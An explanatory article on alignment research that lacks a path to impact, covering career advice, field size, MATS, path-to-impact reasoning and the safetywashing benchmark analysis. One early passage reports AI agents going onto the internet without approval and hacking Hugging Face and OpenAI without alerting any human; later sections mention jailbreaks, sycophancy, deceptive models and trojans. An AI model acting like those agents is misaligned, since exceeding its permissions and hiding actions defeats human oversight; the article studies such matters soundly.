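# Alignment research with no path to impact: how it arises, how to recognise it and how to avoid it

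## The warning and the field it was written for

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, especially systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A person can spend years on it and publish good papers without reducing the risk of one. Charlie Rogers-Smith warned newcomers about this in the June 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, writing that people get stuck in "research that sounds like it helps but doesn't actually have a path to impact". A path to impact is a chain of plausible steps from a research result to lower risk from AI. Rogers-Smith gave two examples, "random robustness or interpretability research", and added that the same thing can happen to people who join a safety team, a group inside an AI company whose stated task is to make the company's models safe.

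The warning takes up only a few lines of a long document and makes most sense alongside the surrounding advice. Rogers-Smith was writing for people who already accepted the case for alignment work but had not begun. The advice was to spend their first years after university becoming excellent at machine learning or theory, wherever they would grow fastest. That might well be outside alignment, because most of the good mentors worked in other fields. But Rogers-Smith warned that people who go elsewhere to build skills may never switch to the most valuable work they could do, because they can easily persuade themselves that their current job is already helping. To guard against this, Rogers-Smith recommended that they keep developing their own views on alignment, discuss career decisions with people who know the field better, and keep intending to ask, once they have the skills, where they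 could do the best alignment research.

The guide is less consistent about safety teams than the warning suggests. In an earlier passage, Rogers-Smith wrote that people talk themselves into useless work even at labs that claim a safety focus, but then called a job at Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood Research or OpenAI a safe bet. The two claims may be compatible if he meant that these labs are a safe bet as employers, even though individual projects there can still be useless.

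The warning about "random" projects concerns picking one in robustness or interpretability with no particular reason to think it is one of the good ones. It doesn't dismiss both areas as worthless, since Rogers-Smith held elsewhere in the guide that some directions within them are orders of magnitude more valuable than others. But the guide gives no example of a bad project and no rule for spotting one. Rogers-Smith also reported that most alignment researchers think most alignment research other than their own is somewhere between useless and harmful, which complicates the advice to ask them.

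The subject here is research that would not reduce the risk even if every experiment succeeded. This is different from research that fails. A team might spend a year on a method for detecting when a language model lies and find that it detects nothing. That is ordinary research, and developers would have had a use for the method if it had worked.

### What alignment research is for

AI companies now offer agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision and do not always stay within their instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed that agents had gone onto the internet when they were not supposed to and done things nobody had approved. In OpenAI's case, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), swarms of agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, an open-source software platform, and OpenAI itself, without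 alerting any human.

Most alignment researchers worry about a larger version of this. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career guide that credits Rogers-Smith's help, describes the worst case as a future system with aims its makers did not want, which forms and carries out plans that leave humanity without influence over what happens next. According to the guide, any practical remedy must leave the system useful enough to compete with less safe rivals and must keep working as systems improve. Many techniques that work well on today's models might fail on more advanced ones.

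More testing alone will not settle the matter, because tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious ones remain (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Robustness and interpretability both look like answers to this problem.

Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly on unusual inputs, or on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. For example, a car's sign-reading software may recognise a clean stop sign every time but misread one with snow or a few stickers on it. A robustness researcher looks for such cases and tries to train the model to handle them correctly.

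Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Suppose a model sorts photographs of moles into harmless and dangerous, and gets nearly all of them right. Its score wouldn't show if it was responding to the ruler that doctors lay beside a mole they are worried about, and hardly at all to the mole, but someone who examined its internal workings might discover this.

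Either kind of work could plausibly help prevent a catastrophe. People fear that a powerful system will behave well in the laboratory and badly in some unfamiliar situation, and developers who could identify its aims by examining its internals would not have to wait for that situation to find out. But a sign reader that still works when signs have stickers on them is a long way from that, and so is an account of how one model handles moles. 80,000 Hours lists both areas among the exciting approaches to safety, yet still tells readers to think carefully about how, or whether, a particular piece of research reduces the risk. The same guide notes that a good deal of relevant university work isn't labelled as safety research, so the label is a poor guide to which work is relevant.

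### Where the work happens

In 2022 so few places did alignment research that one person could more or less list them. For experimental work outside universities, Rogers-Smith named DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. Theoretical work came from a few academics, some grant-funded independent researchers, a few people at DeepMind, and two small non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center.

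*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical side of the field at about 300 full-time researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, at 67 active organisations. Its table gives an idea of the spread:

| Kind of place | Example | Estimated full-time technical staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | Anthropic | 40 |
| Company safety team | Google DeepMind | 30 |
| University group | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 10 |
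| Non-profit | METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities | 31 |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | 50 |

Ten of the organisations, with roughly a fifth of the staff, are classed as interpretability groups. Anthropic is one of them, which inflates the share. All these figures are rough estimates. Their compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what they call an intuitive guess. Commenters thought the company numbers were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people.

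Not every large developer has such a team, either. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a by-product of several weeks of mapping the field, records surprise that DeepSeek and xAI "basically don't have safety teams". The same notes call the 2022 guide a "blast from the past" and contain a guess that the people who followed it are now among the most impactful in the world. The guess may be right about many of them, but nobody seems to have checked how many ended up in the position Rogers-Smith described.

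Universities have lost ground over the same period. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research shifting to AI companies and to non-profits that have more money and move faster than computer science departments. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that many researchers feel they must be in industry to work on the best models, although some company employees report little more access than academics have. If ambitious newcomers now aim for company jobs, Rogers-Smith's remark that a safety team is no protection applies to more people than it did when it was made.

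Many of those newcomers first go through a training programme. The best known is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. The programme announced on its *Summer 2026* page had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applications grew faster than places. Transformer reports that they rose about twentyfold over three years, and that getting in became nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

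Fellows get their projects in different ways. In the largest stream of the summer 2026 programme, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch ideas, and fellows get about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. Other mentors assign the direction. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Pranjal Garg, 2026) draws on project lists from MATS and three similar programmes (SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp). It describes each project as a bet, from which an outsider can sometimes guess how the senior researcher behind it expects to do good. A newcomer who signs up takes on that bet, often before having any view on whether it is a good one.

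MATS required fellows to write a report by the middle of its autumn 2026 programme, setting out the threat their project addresses and its theory of change, the researcher's own account of the path to impact. The results MATS advertises are that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that the programme has produced more than 215 publications in four years. Those are respectable figures for a training programme, but they would be the same if a large part of the research led nowhere.

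### Counting safety papers

The published literature has grown much faster than the workforce. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number more than tripled in one year, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

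Silva, who works with Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Oduro, who works with the Data & Society Research Institute, wanted to know how a field that claims to protect humanity treats racism against Black people. They found that none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named a Black community. The counts that matter here were a step towards answering their question. To get them, they had a language model read every title and abstract and sort the papers into four classes, with doubtful cases going to safety or ethics. In a second round, they removed papers in which safety was only a side note. This round was the least reliable part of the procedure. When another model repeated it, the two agreed on 85% of papers, and a good part of that agreement would have arisen by chance, since most papers passed.

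Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 (34.9%) were on interpretability, the largest topic. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, came second with 422. Four topics close to the catastrophes that motivate the field had 28 papers between them: keeping control of untrustworthy systems, models that scheme or deceive, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risk. These counts could easily mislead, because the study left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers put a lot of their work.

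These counts depend on how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They limited it to research on highly capable systems and the dangers of misaligned aims, misuse and loss of control. They put work on narrow or already deployed models in a separate class, reliability and explanation. A paper that makes a sign-reading model robust to stickers therefore counts as reliability, while one that makes a chatbot robust to trick prompts counts as safety. The definition is looser for interpretability, where a paper that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety even if it studies a toy model. Some of interpretability's 34.9% must come from that rule.

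A comparison in the paper's appendix gives an idea of how much the definition of safety matters. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier sorted papers from overlapping conferences using a broader definition that includes robustness and measuring uncertainty. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro's classifier labelled 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics.

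Silva and Oduro kept the reliability class separate so that generic improvements would not be counted as safety research, a concern close to Rogers-Smith's. But their rules classify papers by the kind of model and the topic of the abstract. A study of a toy network therefore counts as safety research even if no one could trace a route from its findings to a safer advanced system, while a study of image classifiers is excluded even if someone could.

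## What counts as a path to impact

An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has such a route, because most of the route lies outside the paper. It runs from the finding through other people's decisions to systems that may not exist yet. Suppose a team builds a detector that shows when a language model is lying. The detector reduces the risk of a catastrophe only if all of the following are true:

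1. The result holds. The detector responds to lies and not to some quirk of the test questions.
2. It carries over to the systems that matter. A detector that works on today's chatbots must also work on a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which may represent things differently or be better at hiding its lies.
3. Someone who can act on it does so. This will usually be an AI company, which has to run the detector and take a bad result seriously.
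4. Risk falls. The company's response has to leave the world safer, and not just the company's own product.
5. It would not have happened anyway. If another team would have published the same detector a month later, the first team's counterfactual impact (the difference its work makes compared with what would have happened without it) is one month.

A company can act on alignment research without reducing risk. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained how in a comment on Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). Nanda was keen on auditing, which means examining a finished model for signs of bad aims before releasing it. Shah replied that if the model is fine, the audit changes nothing, and if the model is dangerous, its developer holds it back and someone less careful releases another one. An audit could still delay dangerous releases by convincing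 everyone else of the danger. But Shah called that path "pretty conjunctive", because people must have been uncertain beforehand, the evidence must convince most of them, and the delay must be long enough to matter. He preferred to use the same tools during training, which reduces risk if the model would otherwise have become deceptive and the tools prevent it.

Shah added that counting conditions isn't enough, since each one also needs a probability. Shah's comment missed a path to impact, even though Shah is an experienced researcher and was thinking about exactly this question. A year later Shah said that the comment had undersold auditing, because rivals who know that a developer audits its models thoroughly may worry less about what it will release, and so feel less pressure to race.

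### A worked example

A path works only if every link holds, so the probabilities of the links multiply. The two projects below and their figures are invented for illustration. Each figure is the chance that a link holds, given that the links above it have held.

| Link | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| The result holds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It carries over to the systems that matter | 0.3 | 0.6 |
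| Someone who can act on it does so | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nobody else would have done it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.009 | 0.045 |

The table leaves out the fall in risk, which is assumed to be the same for both projects. If success would cut the chance of a catastrophe by D, Project A is worth 0.009 × D and Project B is worth 0.045 × D. Project B is worth five times as much because its results are twice as likely to carry over and two and a half times as likely to be used, although the research itself is no more likely to work. A reviewer who looked only at whether the results were sound would have no reason to prefer either project.

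A path to impact fails if any step has no chance of happening. If Project A's method made a model so slow that no company would ever use it, the chance of adoption would be 0, and so would the product. Even if the team then made its result certain, raising the first figure from 0.5 to 1, the product would still be 0.

If a project has more than one path to impact, their values can be added. Suppose Project A's result, if it holds, might also persuade a regulator to tighten a rule, with a chance of 0.1, and there is again a 0.3 chance that nothing else would have persuaded them. This second path is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015, which brings Project A's total to 0.024. Adding the values this way is valid only if the new rule and the company's use of the method would each remove the same amount of risk, without overlap. Both paths fail if the result is wrong, because both depend on it.

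This method is weak because nobody has measured the probabilities. Someone who liked Project A could raise each of its four figures by half, to 0.75, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.45. None of these looks absurd, and the product is now 0.046, slightly better than Project B. A sceptic could lower the product by splitting a path into more steps, since ten steps at a generous 0.8 each give only about 0.11. Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, similarly complains that people can fit numerical models of large questions, such as when advanced AI will arrive, to what they already believed, even with only a few adjustable numbers. Ngo would rather read a short summary of what the modeller learned. For Project A, that summary would be that adoption is the least likely step, and the team could learn more about it by talking to a few people at AI companies than by adjusting the 0.2.

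### Four cases that are easy to confuse

A project has no path if one of its links is impossible. Suppose a method for checking a neural network requires a person to look at every connection. It might work perfectly on a network with a few hundred connections, but nobody could use it on a leading model, which has billions. If there is no prospect of automating the job, and nobody could build on the method in another way, further success on small networks won't help.

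Project A has a path, though an improbable one. That alone is no reason to drop it, since one success can make up for many failures. Ngo expects most research to fail, including whole research directions. But people working on an improbable project should be able to say where its path is most likely to fail. If they can't, they may be calling a project ambitious when it has no path.

Some research has a path to impact that nobody can see yet. Ngo's example is the study of finches' beaks, which ended up advancing nearly all of biology. Beforehand, such work looks the same as work with no path, so anyone can claim that their research has an unseen one, and researchers disagree about how much weight that claim deserves.

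Safety research can also have a path to harm. The usual fear is that it will make models more capable. One commenter on Nanda's list thought that a better understanding of models would be bad because engineers could use it to find and remove whatever limits performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give a different example in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They point out that a very reliable method for finding and removing trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, could lead armed forces to trust AI more and use it in weapons, though they judge the benefits to be larger. Such harms count against a project's benefits, so a project with a sound path to lower risk can still do more harm than good.

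### Indirect paths

Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "simplistic" to require all safety work to show that it reduces risk directly. Their argument comes from safety engineering, where investigators have moved away from looking for a single root cause for an accident. A tight budget or an alarm that operators have learned to ignore can contribute as much as the part that broke. By the same reasoning, making a safety feature cheaper helps even without fixing any particular failure, because future developers are more likely to include the feature.

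This is a good reason not to demand one neat chain from every paper. Researchers should still say which background condition their work improves and who will behave differently because of it. Four indirect paths come up often, and each can be genuine or an excuse.

Training the researcher is the path to impact that is hardest to judge. Despite the warnings in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith tells beginners not to worry about whether their projects help with alignment, and advises them to find a supervisor who has time for them and regularly publishes at good conferences, then work on something that supervisor finds interesting. Good feedback matters more at that stage, according to Rogers-Smith.

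The two pieces of advice are compatible if a project's path to impact can be what the student learns from it. Suppose a student spends a summer making an image classifier robust to blurred photographs. The paper may do nothing for the safety of advanced AI, but the summer was still well spent if the student learned to run experiments and that skill later made them better at work that does have a path. The impact then depends much more on whether the student moves on, which Rogers-Smith feared people would fail to do, than on whether the classifier improved. Someone who can name the skill they still lack, and say roughly when they will look for other work, has a path. Building skills is no longer a good reason to continue after eight papers on blurred photographs.

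Rogers-Smith expects more of longer commitments. One question for people considering a PhD is whether they could do work there that is directly or indirectly useful for alignment and has a path to impact. If not, the PhD looks like a worse choice. Ngo agrees that the best mentor may be outside alignment, but wants PhD students to check that their mentor would be excited to supervise relevant work, because a PhD takes years and advanced AI may not be far off.

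Rogers-Smith's advice on grant applications is useful well beyond grants. Applicants whose project is meant to help alignment directly should give their best guess at whether and how it will. Applicants who want to advance their careers should explain how the grant would do that, compared with what would happen without it. Both are respectable reasons to do a project, but it is a problem when people use the first to get funding and switch to the second when someone questions the result.

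Another indirect path is evidence for policy. Several entries on Nanda's list take this path. For example, if researchers found a model that seemed well behaved but was actually deceptive, it would be much easier to persuade developers to slow down. The path is credible when researchers can name an open decision, the specific people who will make it rather than "policymakers" in general, and a result that would change their minds. Even a striking result may not be enough. Another commenter on the list doubted that developers would heed an audit unless it uncovered something as blatant as a workable plan to kill many people, and thought they might instead train the model until the warning went away.

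The value of a tool for other researchers depends on what they do with it. A small discussion group rated the theories on Nanda's list, and the highest-rated was that interpretability would speed up the rest of alignment research by showing why a model gives bad answers. That is a real benefit if the tools help people who study bad answers make more progress. If the only users are other interpretability researchers building more tools, the benefit depends entirely on a later project that has its own path to impact.

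The last of the four is drawing in academics. Hendrycks and Mazeika emphasise this because a good dataset or benchmark turns a vague worry into a problem that many people can work on. They recommend "microcosms", simple present-day problems that share important features with those they expect later, and advise against making these as realistic as possible, since a problem with too many futuristic features may be too hard to study. But each simplification makes it less certain that the results will carry over. A benchmark that attracts a hundred academics succeeds only if the simplified problem keeps what made it relevant to the original worry. Otherwise, a hundred more people are doing work with no path to impact. Choosing a task that avoids this is a large part of testing a project.

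### Asking researchers to write it down

Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper, published in the same month as Rogers-Smith's guide, has an appendix containing the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire for authors to fill in about their own work. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential.) Eight of its fifteen questions are about how the work would make advanced AI safer, six are about whether it also advances capability, and one is for anything else the authors want to mention.

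Seven of the questions need a written answer. Authors have to explain how the work is supposed to reduce existential risk, list its direct and diffuse effects separately, and describe a future in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also have to name a way in which it might bring the danger closer. The other eight are boxes to tick, and a tick generally counts against the work. Several match links in the chain:

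- Does the finding rest on strong theoretical assumptions, or lack a demonstration on leading models? If so, it may not hold or carry over.
- Would the method cost a lot in capability or profit? If so, companies under competitive pressure will probably not adopt it.
- Is it implausible that any practical system could do the task much better than people? If so, a future human-level AI might make the work obsolete.

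There is no score, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer decides whether a paper is relevant.

One of their completed sheets is for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes a network more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. The paper dealt with small alterations to images. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect it to catastrophe by comparing a powerful AI to an attacker. If people give the AI a flawed measure of what they want, it will search for unintended ways to score well, just as an attacker searches for an image that the network gets wrong. Adversarial training might help make the measure harder to exploit.

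They concede that the paper's measure of small changes may be irrelevant to that problem, but argue that the general method could still apply with a different measure. They also tick the box for competitive pressure. Adversarial training made networks less accurate on ordinary images and considerably more expensive to train, so most people using image classifiers did without it. The completed sheet openly shows where the path was weak, but not whether it was good enough. A reader could accept every answer and still think the project wasn't worth pursuing.

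The paper includes five completed sheets, all for papers that its authors believe reduce existential risk and at least two for their own earlier work. None is for a paper that sounds relevant but isn't, so it remains unclear whether the questions would expose such a paper. An imaginative author can think of a disaster in which almost any AI paper would help, and a compulsory form encourages people to do this hastily before a deadline. The sheet does commit authors to one written claim that others can attack, whereas without it they can give each audience a different account. But this helps only if someone reads the answers and objects to the bad ones.

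Nanda's longlist, from earlier in 2022, was more casual. Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, spent one to three hours collecting 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce existential risk, and suggested that readers rate each out of ten to find out what they believed. In the discussion group's ratings, which Nanda stressed were quick guesses, helping regulators came second to last and helping rival developers to trust each other came last. Both ranked below an entry on whether understanding AI systems needed a theory of impact at all.

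The list inspired a session at a 2023 workshop for AI researchers, written up as *Impact stories for model internals*, and the long critique *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* began as a reply to it. Nanda later became less sure of the exercise, and reported going back and forth on whether to think about such theories day to day or just do good science and take the easy wins. Either way, Nanda thought it better to keep several paths in mind than to plan backwards from one "specific and fragile theory of change". Keeping several helps because the value of separate paths adds up. But a long list also makes it easy to retreat to another entry whenever someone refutes the first, and even nineteen paths are worth nothing if each has a factor of zero.

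Neither document became a standard form. The clearest requirement to state a path to impact in 2025 and 2026 is at MATS, and it follows the pattern set by the instructions in MATS's *Research Plan* (2024). Fellows wrote two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours, and graders gave up to 40 of 100 points for the theory of change and 20 for the threat it addressed. To score well, a fellow had to give a reasonable mechanism, state the main assumptions and say how the project might fail. The reading list included Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper. By summer 2025, MATS was awarding places in its 6–12 month extension largely on the mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of the plan.

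There is little evidence that this improves anyone's judgement. In the MATS programme of winter 2023–24, fellows rated their improvement at constructing a theory of change at 1.25 points out of 10, less than their gains in technical depth, breadth of knowledge or research taste. An unsigned analysis of MATS data from May 2026 reports that plan scores correlate only weakly with mentors' evaluations of the fellows, and that the correlation has weakened with each cohort. The weak correlation is not conclusive, because the same analysis finds that mentors' ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, and a fellow can impress a mentor with a project that leads nowhere. Nobody in either case measured whether the projects reduced risk.

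For summer 2026, MATS also gave applicants a "theory of change" score from 0 to 100, which measured how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering. Someone could score well by knowing what MATS worries about, without being able to defend any step in a path to impact.

Funders differ in what they ask applicants to show. MATS told its 2024 fellows that they would need a threat model and a theory of change to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, among others. Larger funders tend to ask whether a project fits an agenda they have already written. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed research areas, each with its own eligibility criteria, and gave background on threats a project might address. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) welcomes proposals outside its listed questions if they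 clearly advance the agenda's scientific aims. In *Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines requires a one-page summary and judges how directly the proposal addresses important problems. No major machine-learning conference seems to require authors to explain how their work would reduce catastrophic risk.

A funder that writes the agenda has done most of the reasoning about the path to impact. Specialists from other fields can then contribute more easily, because they don't first have to defend a view about how AI might cause a catastrophe. But if the funder is wrong about one step in the path, every project it funds in that area has the same flaw, and the researchers may never have had to look for it.

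## Safety research that mainly measures or advances capability

A project with no path to impact mainly wastes the researcher's time. Other projects done in the name of safety have large effects, but mostly by making models more capable. Still others measure capability and report the result as safety. Capability is what a model can do, whatever people use it for. Suppose a company trains a larger model, which does better on a truthfulness test because it knows more. If the company announces this as a safety advance, it is safetywashing, which means presenting general gains in capability as progress on safety. This can happen without dishonesty, since the people who ran the test may believe the announcement.

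### Testing the benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses a three-step test to identify the benchmarks that make this easy. If a safety benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, a developer can score higher on it just by building a more capable model.

1. **Collect capability scores.** They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including exam questions, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more merely because its scores were more spread out.
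2. **Reduce them to one number.** Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differ most. If B₁ to B₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, its capability score is w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₁₂B₁₂. This first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance, so one number holds most of the difference between the models. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, for example, and Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.
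3. **Compare the rankings.** They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, turned so that higher always meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders.

If neither ranking has ties, that correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, S is 2 and the correlation is 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. The correlation is 100% when the two orders are identical and −100% when they are opposite.

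They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Some of the results were:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
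| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Robustness, static tests | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Robustness, static tests | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Robustness, jailbreaks | Human-written prompts | −31.4% |
| Robustness, jailbreaks | TAP | −42.8% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

One study found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to capability. The two alignment benchmarks, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, were among the clearest cases. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and its grades are meant to match human preferences. People prefer correct, well-written answers, so more capable models usually score higher on both. Neither benchmark was built to reveal whether a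 model has aims its developers did not want.

Robustness tests differ in how their results relate to capability. Static tests use fixed collections of awkward inputs, such as sentences with typos or misleading wording. On AdvGLUE, these alterations barely changed the correlation between scores and capability, which was 61.7% for the unaltered questions. More capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to give users the answer they seemed to want.

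Safetywashing can happen even when a benchmark's makers warn against it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with a clear right answer as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for prejudice. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues attribute such cases partly to public relations and the wording of grant applications, but also to reputation. Readers tend to count work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, even if the same paper would have passed for ordinary capability work under other names.

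### What a correlation can and can't show

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. Later studies have found less obvious problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge's main score combines right and wrong answers in a way that gives 0.690 to a model that answers "unsafe" every time. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

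The benchmarks with low correlations also don't measure one shared quality called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared such benchmarks using Ren and colleagues' data and found that many were barely related to each other, apart from the three jailbreak tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, covering eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so high scores on refusal tests partly reflect general caution.

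A high correlation suggests that the property will probably improve without special effort, as companies build more capable models for other reasons. It does not show that the property is unimportant. The test is best used to judge counterfactual impact, the last link in the chain set out earlier. A researcher choosing between two problems has reason to prefer the one that larger models won't solve.

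The correlation also depends on how a benchmark scores answers. Calibration, for example, is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that says 60% and is right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. The first model therefore scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, purely because the first is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and calibration as measured by the Brier score, but a 20.1% correlation when they measured calibration error alone.

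Even the Brier score can be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, since accuracy then stays roughly the same. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers will keep to same-model comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a better model is an easy way to raise the score. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design.

### Newer models

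The 2024 figures come from the generation of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mixtral, and current models are far more capable. Wang and colleagues came closest to repeating the test on newer models, although they used a simpler measure of capability, the average of two exam-style benchmarks. Across about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of 60% with success at multi-step retail tasks, −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8% with resisting jailbreaks. When they enlarged the set to about 40 models, the blackmail figure moved to −16% and the jailbreak figure to 34%, but both changes could be due to chance.

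*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, also found little connection between capability and safety, with an ordinary correlation of about 10%. It measured capability by models' ratings on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Within about a year, one group of researchers examined this leaderboard as an alignment benchmark and another used it as a measure of capability.

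Old correlations need rechecking. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was negative in 2024 but slightly positive in Wang and colleagues' enlarged set. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) tested twelve models and found that the larger ones were mostly safer on a combined score. That score is weak evidence, since the paper presents it only as a description and two of its four parts measure almost the same thing. But if jailbreak resistance does now rise with capability, one possible reason is that companies put more safety training into their strongest models. The high correlation would then result from successful safety research. Ren and colleagues' advice to move on to other problems would still make sense, but it would be wrong to conclude that greater capability had caused the improvement.

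A correlation across all models can't separate these explanations, because the strong models come from a few companies that each train differently. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed a good deal in safety from one developer to another. Among models from the same developer, the link between capability and safety averaged close to zero. They also warn that small samples can mislead. Two of their safety benchmarks had a correlation of −64% across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 2% across 18.

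### The verdict on alignment theory

Ren and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their results, that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research" and that measurement should replace it. They use "alignment theory" to mean reasoning verbally from a large risk back to a research problem.

The paper argues that reasoning without measurement can't tell you which benchmarks are independent of capability. For most areas, it lists arguments on both sides. Robustness might be separate from capability because it concerns rare cases rather than average performance, or it might be the same thing because a model that copes with harder situations is a better model. Both arguments sound reasonable, and the answer turned out to differ from benchmark to benchmark, which is a good reason not to trust a plausible argument about a benchmark that nobody has measured.

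The study by Ren and colleagues gives stronger reason to doubt some alignment benchmarks than to give up reasoning from threats. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, wrote the arguments for both sides, and the study did not test predictions that alignment theorists had made beforehand. Many of the arguments are about whether a problem matters, which a correlation can't settle. A high correlation for Chatbot Arena counts against using it to measure alignment, but is little evidence about whether a future system might pursue aims its developers did not want. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if such failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks miss them.

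"Safetywashing" also reasons from threats. It skips the arguments about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, because more capable models will obviously have more of it. The measurements confirmed this, since scores on the benchmarks that reward a lack of such knowledge had correlations with capability of between −81% and −88%. The paper also advises researchers to work on flaws that will appear or remain in future models. Nobody can calculate a correlation for a model that doesn't exist, so following this advice means thinking ahead about what could go wrong. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who co-wrote the paper, had asked researchers to do this in their x-risk sheet two years earlier.

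Researchers need to reason from threats to decide what is worth measuring. The correlation can then show whether a benchmark measures it separately from capability, but this check is not always available. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. Their test therefore does not cover most interpretability research, the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers.

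### Human feedback, WebGPT and ChatGPT

The longest-running dispute about alignment work that advanced capability is over reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Supervised learning, the simpler alternative, trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.

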